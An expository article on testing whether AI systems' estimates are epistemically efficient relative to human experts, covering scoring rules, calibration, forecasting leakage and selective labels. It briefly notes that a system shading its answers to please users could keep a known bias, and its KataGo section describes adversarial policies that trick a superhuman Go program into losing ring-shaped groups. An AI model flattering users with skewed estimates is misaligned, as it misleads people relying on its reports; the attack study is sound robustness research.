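# How to Test Whether an AI System Is Epistemically Efficient Relative to Human Experts

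## What it means for a system to be epistemically efficient

An AI system is epistemically efficient relative to a group of people in some domain if those people cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. The estimates might be probabilities of disease, forecasts of next month's inflation or guesses at what a house will sell for. They can still be badly wrong, but people in the group cannot improve them by adjusting them, because they don't know beforehand which way to adjust. The term comes from writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The idea is older, and economists have spent decades testing market prices and economic forecasts for much the same property.

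*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article by the early AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the online reference site Arbital, defines an efficient agent as one that "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". Yudkowsky gives the example of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The estimate may not be exactly right, but nobody should expect to be able to predict that it will be 10% too high. The superintelligence can follow any reasoning that leads a person to that prediction and lower its estimate accordingly.

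### The analogy with market prices

Yudkowsky compares epistemic efficiency to short-term prices in heavily traded markets. Someone who claims they can repeatedly predict 10% monthly moves in the shares of large American companies is almost certainly mistaken. Prices do turn out to be wrong, and sometimes correct sharply, but nobody seems able to reliably predict those corrections a month ahead. Yudkowsky argues that we should be at least as sceptical of someone who proposes to outdo an efficient agent as of an uncle who boasts about a large profit on General Motors stock.

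Aswath Damodaran's textbook chapter *Market Efficiency* defines an efficient price as an unbiased estimate of true value. The price can be far from true value, as long as the gap is random and unrelated to anything an investor can observe. For example, shares that are cheap relative to earnings must be no more likely to be undervalued than expensive ones. Roughly half of all investors will still beat an efficient market by luck in any given period, before costs. An expert who came closer than an AI system on a handful of cases may also have been lucky.

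Damodaran also insists that efficiency is relative to an investor group and a body of information. A trader with inside knowledge can still beat a price that reflects all public information. The same is true of AI systems, as an example from mathematics illustrates. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) add up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Without calculating the roots, one would sensibly guess 4.5 per digit, or 90 in total. The true sum is 78. The guess is efficient relative to people without a calculator, who could not have said which way it would miss, but not relative to people with one, who can find that it is too high. Only the comparator differs between the two cases, meaning the people one tests the system against, with their tools, time and incentives.

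### Estimates and actions

Yudkowsky distinguishes epistemic efficiency from *instrumental* efficiency, which concerns what an agent does. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. An ordinary chess player should treat a strong chess program as instrumentally efficient, and so conclude that its moves are good even when they look silly.

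The market can estimate a company's value well even while the company acts badly. A share price often jumps when a company fires its chief executive, because many traders had known for years that keeping the person was a mistake but had no way to make money by correcting it. Companies' own estimates fall short of epistemic efficiency relative to humans, according to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, except perhaps in narrow domains where a very few companies run well-subsidised internal prediction markets. Estimates are also easier to test than actions, because an estimate can eventually be compared with the outcome, while nobody sees how an untried strategy would have gone.

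### Errors, scores and calibration

The *estimate* is the number the system gives and the *outcome* is what happens. The *signed error* is the outcome minus the estimate. If a system values a house at 300,000 and it sells for 320,000, the signed error is +20,000, and the plus sign means the estimate was too low. For a yes-or-no event, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 70% has a signed error of +0.3 or −0.7.

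Predicting which way a system is wrong means predicting the sign of its *average* error over a set of cases chosen in advance. Someone who trusts a 70% forecast can predict that its error (the outcome minus the forecast) will probably be positive, because the event will probably happen. This doesn't show that the forecast is biased, since the average error over many such events is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero.

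Testers also need a way to score forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the problem to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a penalty that forecasters couldn't reduce by misreporting their beliefs. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. Brier's penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while an exaggerated report of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.25. If the penalty were the plain gap instead, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1, so the forecaster would have a reason to exaggerate.

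The *Brier score* is the average of these squared gaps, and lower is better. Forecasts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, with outcomes 1, 1, 0 and 0, give (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.125. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Other proper rules exist, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data, so it's wise to pick the rule before looking at the results.

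*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70 of 100 days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is useful because, as *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) notes, many decision procedures can treat a calibrated predictor's outputs as true probabilities and lose little by it. But calibration falls far short of efficiency. If a hospital model gives each of 200 discharged patients a 50% chance of returning within a month, and 100 of them return, the model is perfectly calibrated. But if the nurses know which 100 patients live alone, and 80 of those return compared with 20 of the others, the nurses could have said beforehand that the model's estimates were too low for patients living alone and too high for the rest.

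### The hypothesis as a formula

A *correction* is a change to the system's estimate that uses only what people know before the outcome. Write c(x) for the correction on case x: positive to push the estimate up, negative to push it down, zero to leave it alone. The hypothesis that a system is efficient says that no correction the people could propose has any systematic relation to the system's errors. With f(x) for the estimate and y for the outcome:

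**E[ c(x) · (y − f(x)) ] = 0 for every c in C**

Here E means the average over cases in the domain, and C is the set of corrections that the comparator could propose beforehand.

The nurses' correction is +1 for patients who live alone and −1 for the rest. The average error is +0.3 in the first group and −0.3 in the second, so the product of correction and error averages 0.3 and the model fails.

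This product is the right thing to look at because it decides whether a correction can reduce squared error. Add some multiple k of the correction to the estimate, and the average squared error changes by

−2k · E[c · (y − f)] + k² · E[c²].

If the average product is zero, only the second term remains, and any adjustment makes the score worse. If it isn't zero, the best multiple is k = E[c · (y − f)] / E[c²], and the gain is the square of the average product, divided by E[c²]. For the nurses, k is 0.3, which moves the estimates to 80% and 20% and lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. Christiano and colleagues prove the equivalence in general. They also show that if no single correction in the set helps, no combination of them with fixed weights helps either.

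Researchers on algorithmic fairness use the same condition with a tolerance. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a predictor multiaccurate if, for every test in a chosen class, the average product of test and error stays below some small number. They check this by having a learning algorithm search labelled data for a pattern that correlates with the predictor's errors. In a test of efficiency relative to experts, the experts do this search instead of the algorithm. Kim and colleagues explain that the class has to be limited because a predictor could pass every conceivable test only by getting every label exactly right. For the same reason, the hypothesis covers only corrections that particular people could propose.

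It matters a lot whether those people see the system's estimate first. Suppose a system answers 90% on half its cases and 10% on the other half, when the true frequencies are 80% and 20%. Its errors average zero, so neither raising every estimate nor lowering every estimate improves it. A person who sees the estimates can propose moving them all towards 50%, which does. If C contains every correction that depends on the estimate alone, the zero-average condition already includes calibration. Without calibration, multiaccuracy can be a fairly weak guarantee. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) shows that a predictor can be multiaccurate even when no reprocessing of its outputs recovers a useful pattern that the test class itself contains.

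Correcting an expert's forecast sometimes takes no expertise. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tested whether past revisions to professional macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts predicted later revisions, which they can't do if the forecasts are efficient. This is about the easiest test of efficiency to pass, and the forecasters failed it. Fifty of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation, so a reader who knew only that the forecasters had just raised their number could expect them to raise it again.

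### Unpredictable errors in mathematics

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, tried to turn the same intuition into a design requirement for a *heuristic estimator*. This is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. Christiano and colleagues proposed that such an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

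In one version, the estimator's guess about what it would conclude after seeing more arguments must equal its current guess. An estimator could satisfy this trivially by recognising questions about its own future guesses and returning its current one. The researchers therefore turned to the zero-average-product condition, taken over a distribution of similar expressions. For one simple-looking problem, the expected product of jointly normal random variables, they proved that finding the right weights for combining a few easy partial estimates is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems that almost certainly have no fast solution. For another, the permanent of a matrix (a sum of products of its entries), the estimator that met the condition sometimes gave negative answers for matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's)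 *Research update* rejects the condition as a formalisation and leaves the question open. ARC's work has since moved towards estimating what neural networks do without running them on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that does this for wide, untrained networks with much less computation than random sampling.

Testing is still possible because the hardness result concerns building an estimator that satisfies the condition, whereas a tester only has to check an existing system against outcomes. The negative permanents are also a predictable error. Anyone who sees a negative estimate for a positive matrix can propose raising it to zero. The original set of predictors, C, didn't contain that correction, and the estimator fails once it is added.

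### Why a capable system might be efficient

Markets become efficient because investors who spot an error make money by trading on it until it disappears. No traders correct a forecasting model this way, so we need a different reason to expect it to be efficient. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that an AI would correct any bias it knew of, and that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the remaining errors in its own estimates. The commenter concludes that a superintelligence would already have predicted and removed any error that humans could predict.

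Both premises are stronger than they seem. The premise about known bias assumes that the system reports its honest best estimate; a system that shades its answers to please users could know about a bias and leave it in. The premise about prediction has to mean that the system can foresee *every* error that some human can foresee. Being better at foreseeing errors overall isn't enough, for much the same reason that being more accurate than experts doesn't make a system efficient relative to them. Yudkowsky acknowledges a related requirement, that the agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as predictive as any that a human or human institution uses.

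The premise about prediction is true of a superintelligence by definition, so we can't use the argument to draw conclusions about existing systems. A real system could collect past outcomes, measure its bias on each type of question and correct for it. It may fall short where people can get the outcomes more easily, perhaps because they are there in person. It may also fall short where people notice a pattern from fewer examples, or on types of question where nobody has had the system check itself.

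### Does the threshold matter?

Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, objected in the Arbital comments that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. He argued that a system that is efficient relative to humans is roughly one that is smarter than them in every way, while most of the discussion concerns systems that are smarter in some ways. Neither the safety problem nor a system's economic value changes fundamentally when humans lose their last advantage. The one exception he allowed was how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

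Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that it gives a short answer to people who say an AI will believe something when a human can already see a better inference. He conceded that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. He also claimed that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain can't even play superhuman chess. This is hard to reconcile with his own article, where he says that the chess programs of the time were far stronger than any human but still made moves that a person could reasonably suspect were mistakes.

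Christiano seems to be right on the narrow point, since a system can be dangerous or valuable long before experts run out of corrections to offer. But his exception is what a hospital or forecasting agency needs to know when it decides whether to keep paying experts to adjust a system's estimates. Christiano also needed a closely related idea in his later work. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he asks when an overseer's beliefs capture everything useful in the beliefs of the AI it oversees. He rejects "more accurate on every quantity" as unachievable, because even a person who learns a true fact will move the wrong way on some questions. Instead, he says the overseer's beliefs dominate if a third party who hears both sets of beliefs expects the truth to lie, on average, where the overseer puts it, whatever the AI believes.

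## Why being more accurate is not enough

People who call an AI system superhuman at some kind of prediction usually mean that it makes smaller errors than experts do. Efficiency is a stricter standard. A system that is efficient relative to a group of experts is at least as accurate as they are, but a system can be far more accurate than the experts and still make errors they know how to correct.

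### Efficiency implies accuracy

Write p for the system's estimate, q for the expert's and Y for the outcome. The expert's error, Y − q, is the system's error, Y − p, minus the gap between the two estimates, q − p. Squaring both sides and averaging over cases gives

**E[(Y − q)²] = E[(Y − p)²] + E[(q − p)²] − 2 · E[(Y − p)(q − p)]**

The expert's mean squared error equals the system's mean squared error plus the mean squared disagreement, minus twice the average product of the system's error and the disagreement. That average is positive when the expert tends to go higher than the system where the system is too low, and lower where it is too high.

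An expert who has seen the system's estimate can propose replacing it with their own, so q − p is one of the corrections that the efficiency hypothesis covers. If the system is efficient, the average product of this correction and the system's error is zero, and the expert's mean squared error exceeds the system's by exactly the mean squared disagreement. Suppose an efficient system has a mean squared error of 4 and an expert always differs from it by 3 degrees. The expert's mean squared error is then 4 + 9 = 13. An expert can tie with an efficient system only by agreeing with it in every case. The Brier score is also a mean squared error, so the same result holds for probabilities.

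The argument also applies within any group of cases that the expert can identify beforehand, because using the expert's estimates for those cases and the system's for the rest is also a correction. A diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors overall but less accurate on children is therefore not efficient relative to those doctors.

### A more accurate model that an expert can correct

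A model can be more accurate than an expert without being epistemically efficient relative to that expert. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature in many towns. Even the best possible forecast would have a random error with a variance of 4, or about 2 degrees in a typical case. The model also runs 2 degrees too high in coastal towns, which make up 20% of cases. This adds 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 and brings its mean squared error to 4.8. An expert's forecasts for the same towns have no bias anywhere, but they scatter widely around the best forecast. This adds 5 to the variance and brings the expert's mean squared error to 9, nearly twice the model's.

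But the expert also knows that the model runs high near the coast. Subtracting 2 degrees there cuts the model's mean squared error to 4, which is as low as anyone can get. The expert doesn't have to be good at forecasting temperatures to make this correction, but does need to know where the model goes wrong. Someone who knew only that the model ran 0.4 degrees high on average would subtract 0.4 everywhere and get an error of 4.64.

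A tester could detect the problem without knowing anything about coasts. The mean squared disagreement is 5 + 0.8 = 5.8, so if the model were efficient, the expert's mean squared error would be 4.8 + 5.8 = 10.6. It is only 9, so the expert's disagreements must contain some information about the model's errors. Using that information is harder, because most of the disagreement is scatter. Moving every model estimate about 14% of the way towards the expert's, which is the best fixed share, only reduces the mean squared error from 4.8 to 4.7. The check can also miss what an expert knows. If the expert's forecasts also ran 2 degrees high near the coast, the average product would be zero and the three averages would add up as they do for an efficient model, even though the expert could still state the rule.

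The coastal model might have had all the data it needed and used it badly. In other cases, the expert has information that the system never receives. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes an outcome that is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. X might be a patient's record, and U what a doctor learns by talking to the patient. The algorithm receives only X and uses it well. The expert sees both but reports little more than whether each is positive or negative, with some added noise. For some natural distributions, the algorithm is much more accurate, even after the best linear rescaling of the expert's numbers. But its error consists of U plus noise, and the expert can usually tell whether U is positive. The paper also reports a real case from an emergency department, where physicians were no more accurate than a risk score but had information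 that the score didn't include.

### An efficient forecaster that is poor

A forecaster can also be efficient without being useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster answers 30% every day. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. People who know only how often it rains there can't improve on this, because they can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy. The forecaster is efficient relative to them, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

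Now suppose a meteorologist with satellite images can identify the quarter of days with a 90% chance of rain, and the rest have a 10% chance. The meteorologist's Brier score is 0.09. The forecaster hasn't changed, but is now inefficient relative to the meteorologist. A system can therefore pass an efficiency test either because it is good or because the people testing it know very little.

### KataGo and the ring of stones

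The size and location of the model's bias in the temperature example are invented, but game-playing programs have real errors of this kind. Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, plays Go far better than any human. At every turn it also estimates its probability of winning, and this forecast can be wrong.

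Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit the Go AI KataGo by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy. The first strategy they found worked against a version of KataGo that doesn't look ahead, and got it to end the game too early. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this completely, so they trained again with the rule in place. The new program gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that the researchers judge much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so heavily that each move would take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacking program plays Go badly and loses to amateurs.

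KataGo's own forecasts matter most for epistemic efficiency. In the games it lost, it typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. Midway through such a game, KataGo's 99% forecast gets an average Brier penalty of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. Even a spectator who was hopeless at Go, but who had seen the earlier games and gave KataGo a 3% chance, would average about 0.03.

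People could also learn to play the attack. A Go expert on the research team studied the program's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

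As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo to analyse games for years. If testers had asked strong players in 2021 to predict the direction of KataGo's errors, they would probably have found nothing about rings. The same test would have given a different result once players had seen the attack, even with no change to the program. The error could persist because such positions seldom arise in ordinary play, so it barely reduced KataGo's average accuracy until an opponent began steering games towards them.

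KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but after further training the attacking program won 47% of 400 games against the defended version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

| Defence | Results of newly trained attacks |
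|---|---|
| More than twice as much training on hand-made ring positions | 91% of games won with a new trick that doesn't involve rings, at modest search; 56% won with a larger ring, at heavy search against a later version |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 81% won at modest search by one attacker, which fell to 4% with eight times as much search; 42% won by another at heavy search |
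| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% won at heavy search |

Training protected KataGo against the attacks it had practised on and made new ones harder to find. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human player, and a human expert could copy several of them. The defended programs seem to have learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea, which novices pick up quickly. So someone who knows the general idea can reasonably distrust the program's estimate in such positions even after its developers have fixed the known cases.

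The Go results are limited evidence about other kinds of forecasting, because the attackers chose their own test cases by steering each game into a position that KataGo misjudged. A doctor can't do this with a diagnostic model, and has to see whichever patients come in. The results show that a system far above human level can make large errors that people can predict, but not how much people would gain by correcting it on ordinary cases.

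### Fortresses in chess

Chess players can recognise one kind of engine error from ordinary knowledge of the game. In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) describe a *fortress* as a position in which one side has more or stronger pieces but can't win, because the defender's position is impregnable. The engines of the time added up the pieces and reported a winning advantage. Guid and Bratko ran two leading engines on 12 positions that the chess trainer Mark Dvoretsky had identified as fortresses. They found that a person could spot the mistake by watching the engine's evaluation as it searched deeper. The evaluation stayed high but stopped rising, whereas in a position that is really won it tends to keep rising.

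Engines have improved enormously since then, but they still misjudge some fortresses. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, call modern engines "decisively superhuman" and say that Stockfish is generally considered the strongest. Yet Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a game in which Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and rated a drawn fortress at +7. Its rating stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves. In an April 2025 game described in The Spectator's chess column, Stockfish again rated its position as an essentially certain win when its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, had a fortress. Stockfish still won the match, but the column said of that game that "Humans can readily perceive what Stockfish could not".

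Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Diversifying AI*. They collected 53 fortresses and related puzzles, many of them variations on two positions by the physicist Roger Penrose, and checked whether engines could tell a win from a draw or a loss. Stockfish 15 got 42.3% right with two minutes a move and 56.6% with twenty. The researchers say that people can solve most puzzles of this kind, but they cite a 2017 article for this and don't report testing any players on the set.

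There is good evidence that players can predict the direction of Stockfish's error in clear fortresses. A player who sees that the pawns are locked and that the attacker's pieces have no way in can say beforehand that a rating of +7 is too high. This is weaker evidence of how much players could improve Stockfish's ratings overall, because the researchers picked positions they expected engines to get wrong. Players would also lower some ratings that were not too high. Guid and Bratko show a position that looks like a fortress, but White can break through by giving up two pawns. In one position Zahavy and colleagues collected, White is winning but Stockfish calls it a draw, so a player who lowered the rating of every blocked position would make that estimate worse.

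Other engines don't always share Stockfish's error. Without any search, the neural network that Monroe and Chalmers trained gave their fortress a 76% chance of a draw. A person with access to such a network could correct Stockfish there without understanding fortresses, which is one reason to count tools as part of the comparator. Practice also helps, but mostly on positions like those practised. Zahavy and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, that got only 4% of the 53 puzzles right. After practising from the same positions without seeing the answers, it got 96%. It scored 88% on puzzles held back at random, most of which resembled ones it had practised. When the researchers held back one of the Penrose positions and all its variations, it scored 12%.

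*Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a blocked position to argue that Stockfish isn't a chess superintelligence. Stockfish would easily beat any grandmaster, but the post is about whether people can see a mistake in its evaluation, not about how well it plays.

### The four combinations

The table applies both standards to the temperature and rain examples and gives the mean squared errors or Brier scores. It assumes that the coastal rule is the only information the temperature expert has that the model lacks. Under the disagreement formula, a system that is efficient relative to some people can't be less accurate than they are, so the lower-left cell can only contain ties.

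| | Efficient relative to these people | Not efficient relative to these people |
|---|---|---|
| **More accurate than they are** | The temperature model after the coastal correction, against the expert: 4 to 9 | The original temperature model, against the same expert: 4.8 to 9, though the expert can cut the 4.8 to 4 |
| **Not more accurate than they are** | The forecaster who always says 30%, against people who know only how often it rains and say 30% too: 0.21 each | The same forecaster, against the meteorologist: 0.21 to 0.09 |

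## Choosing the domain and collecting clean data

The result of an efficiency test can depend on which cases the testers include, when each side commits to its estimates, and who decides what happened. Testers should settle these points in writing before they collect any estimates. Otherwise they can easily, without meaning to, make the choices that give the result they expected.

### What to put in writing

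Efficiency is a claim about average errors, so the testers have to specify which cases they are averaging over. For example, "every adult discharged from the medical wards between January and June, except transfers" is precise enough for two people working independently to draw up the same list, while "patients at this hospital" is too vague.

The quantity being predicted also needs to be defined carefully. For example, a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital could report the mean or the median. A few patients stay for months, which pulls the mean above the median, so if the system correctly reports medians, its predictions will look too low on average.

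The system being tested includes the prompts, the search tools, the number of runs and any adjustment afterwards, as well as the underlying model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that Bridgewater AIA Labs built from language models. On 498 questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and averaging ten runs lowered it to 0.1140. The raw forecasts were also too close to 50%, and a fixed formula that moved them further from 50% lowered the score to 0.1076. Anyone who knew about this bias could have made much the same correction, so the system might fail an efficiency test unless its specification includes the formula.

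Testers also need to list what each side may see, including other people's forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a language model may match a human crowd by copying it, since the crowd's forecasts are often online. A system that does this may well be efficient relative to people who know only what the crowd thinks, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform on questions no crowd has forecast.

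The AI system and the experts should finalize their estimates at the same time. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would be released just after 4 July, and the market's probability of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. An expert who answered on 28 June would seem to have found a large error in a system that answered on 26 June.

Finally, the specification should name the source that settles each outcome and the person who rules on disputes. Mistakes in the records can look like mistakes in the forecasts. Suppose a system's 98% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but 3% of the recorded outcomes are reversed. The events will appear to happen about 95% of the time, and someone who proposes lowering every 98% to 95% will seem to have found a bias. This error rate is realistic, since Paleka and a different group of co-authors earlier reported rates of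 1–5% when they used an automated search tool to settle questions.

### What makes a domain informative

A good domain has outcomes that arrive soon and are hard to dispute. Its cases recur, so that people can learn the system's habits and testers can check whether a pattern holds up. It also has real experts, because a system can pass when compared with people who know nothing about the subject. Finally, its outcomes don't depend so heavily on luck that skill makes little difference. Nobody can improve on a forecast of 50% for a fair coin, so testers would learn nothing about the system from coin tosses.

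| Domain | Outcomes | Recurrence | Expertise | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Instruments record them within days | Daily, at many sites | Forecasters know the local terrain | Modest for tomorrow, very large for next month |
| Demand for products | Tills record sales, but not customers who found an empty shelf | Weekly, for many products | Planners know about promotions and local events | Large for items that rarely sell |
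| Medical diagnosis | A biopsy or follow-up settles some cases; others rest on opinion | Frequent for common diseases | Doctors examine and talk to patients | Larger for future illness than for present disease |
| Event forecasting | Clear if the question is well written, but sometimes years away | Each question is new, and many share a cause | The best forecasters clearly beat the public | Large |
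| Expert-graded work | The outcome is a grader's opinion | Frequent | Real, but graders disagree | Depends heavily on who does the grading |

Short-range weather forecasting comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Demand forecasting and diagnosis are also good choices if the testers can obtain the missing outcomes.

Event forecasting has real experts. On the 498 questions above, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had a Brier score of 0.111, against 0.145 for the public. But the number of questions can overstate the size of a test. Paleka and colleagues point out that a single event, such as a presidential election, can affect the answers to many questions. A forecaster who guesses the election right may look skilled on all of them.

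Expert-graded work is the hardest to use. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of 28 computing graders who barely agreed with one another despite sharing a marking guide, and who were inconsistent when they re-marked work they had already graded. If a system predicts marks, an expert who knows that one grader is strict can predict the direction of the system's error without knowing how good the work is. Testers can reduce this problem by averaging the marks of several graders who don't see the estimates, and by keeping the experts under test off the panel.

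### Leakage

The safest questions are those whose answers nobody knows yet. Waiting for answers is slow, so researchers often *backtest*, asking a system about past events as if from an earlier date. Backtesting risks leakage, where a forecaster gets information about the outcome that they aren't supposed to have. Leakage to the system makes it look more accurate and harder to correct than it is. Leakage to the experts has the opposite effect, because they seem to find errors they couldn't have found at the time.

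Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast P as a blend of the honest forecast H and the outcome Y:

**P = (1 − w) · H + w · Y**

The leak multiplies the error by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)², so a model that moves halfway to the answer loses three quarters of its squared error. If w is the same in every case, the gain from the best multiple of a given correction is also multiplied by (1 − w)². The nurses who knew which patients lived alone could lower the hospital model's Brier score by 0.09 without a leak, but by only about 0.02 if w were one half.

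To test their model, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Seeing the outcome in one document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and seeing it in 16 improved it by about 0.04. At the highest exposure, the improvement was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth. This is a problem for an efficiency test because the hardest questions give experts the most room to improve on the system.

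Forecasters can also sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that it has already resolved. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question has already resolved can work out that the answer is no. They found that at least 3.8% of one published set of questions, and at least 10% of another, were easy to answer for this kind of reason. Testers can avoid this problem by using only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test whatever the answer.

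Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date fails to prevent leakage, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. A common check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff. The check still flagged four of them for leakage, probably because training data is legitimately more informative about events close to the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with a clean reference, such as archived forecasts from before the outcomes. Against one such archive, GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its cutoff, which suggests leakage.

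Search tools can also leak later information. Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater used a language model to flag search results that revealed such information, then checked 502 search traces by hand. They found 25 leaks. The language model had caught 16 of these and had also flagged 65 clean traces. From these error rates, and 236 flags among 4,411 results, they estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked. The main source was pages that had changed since publication, such as one with a live share price.

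Removing the flagged items raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher check, the researchers replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, and the score rose to 0.1166. So leakage probably improved this system's average score only slightly. But a possible distortion of 0.0007 still matters to a tester who cares about corrections that improve the score by 0.001.

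Each version of the system also needs its own audit. When the researchers switched to OpenAI's OSS-120b, 17.09% of its news queries leaked, affecting 57% of the questions in a second benchmark. Its score on that benchmark looked better than that of any other model they tried.

### Outcomes seen only for some cases

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients with a lump a 20% chance of cancer, and 200 of them do have cancer. Doctors biopsy the 300 they are most worried about and find 120 cancers, a rate of 40%. If nobody follows up the other 700, the model's estimates will look half as high as they should be. Raising every estimate to 40% would look like an improvement, but would make the model worse over the whole population.

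This is the problem of *selective labels*, where testers see outcomes only for cases that someone acted on. The bias can go either way. Doctors choose higher-risk patients for biopsies, so the model's risk estimates look too low when compared with the results. Loan officers turn away many of the applicants most likely to default, so if a bank sees repayments only from applicants it approved, a model's default predictions for all applicants will look too high.

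In the cancer example, the doctors do have information that the model lacks. They could raise its estimates for the 300 and lower them for the other 700, whose true rate is about 11%. But the biopsies can confirm only the increase. The best remedy is to follow up a random sample of the 700, perhaps through a cancer registry a year later. Without follow-up, the testers should limit their claim to patients who had biopsies, or report the full range of overall rates consistent with the biopsies, which here is 12% to 82%.

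### Predictions that change the outcome

A hospital may send a nurse to visit patients whom a model gives a 50% chance of returning. If the visits work and only 30% return, the forecast will look too high even if 50% was right for patients who got no visit. A forecast can also help make itself true, as when a bank refuses credit to a firm because a model predicts that the firm will fail. Self-fulfilling forecasts hide errors that experts might have found.

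Demand forecasts can also distort sales records. Suppose customers will want either 80 or 120 loaves, with equal probability, and the system correctly forecasts an average of 100. The shop bakes 100 loaves, so it sells either 80 or 100, for an average of 90. A planner who says the forecast is too high will seem right, but only because the sales records omit customers who left without bread.

The simplest remedy is to hide the system's estimates from anyone who can affect the outcome until the outcome is known. If people need the estimates sooner, testers can withhold them in a random sample of cases, provided this is safe. The shop could also count unmet demand or, on randomly chosen days, bake enough bread to avoid running out.

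### Questions chosen because the system failed

Testers who choose cases because the system failed on them will make it look less efficient than it is. Suppose a system gives 1,000 events a 90% chance each, and 900 of them happen, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If a tester keeps only the 100 events that didn't happen, every remaining forecast is too high, and anyone who predicted this in advance will have a perfect record on those cases.

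*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google researchers built using a milder form of this selection and released in November 2026. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with each group built from a seed question. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and failing it would seem absurd.

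The top five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four questions in a group. Strong models therefore still fail intermittently on easy questions. Visual perception may be a good place to look for predictable failures, since it was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, though part of that may reflect how many picture questions the benchmark included.

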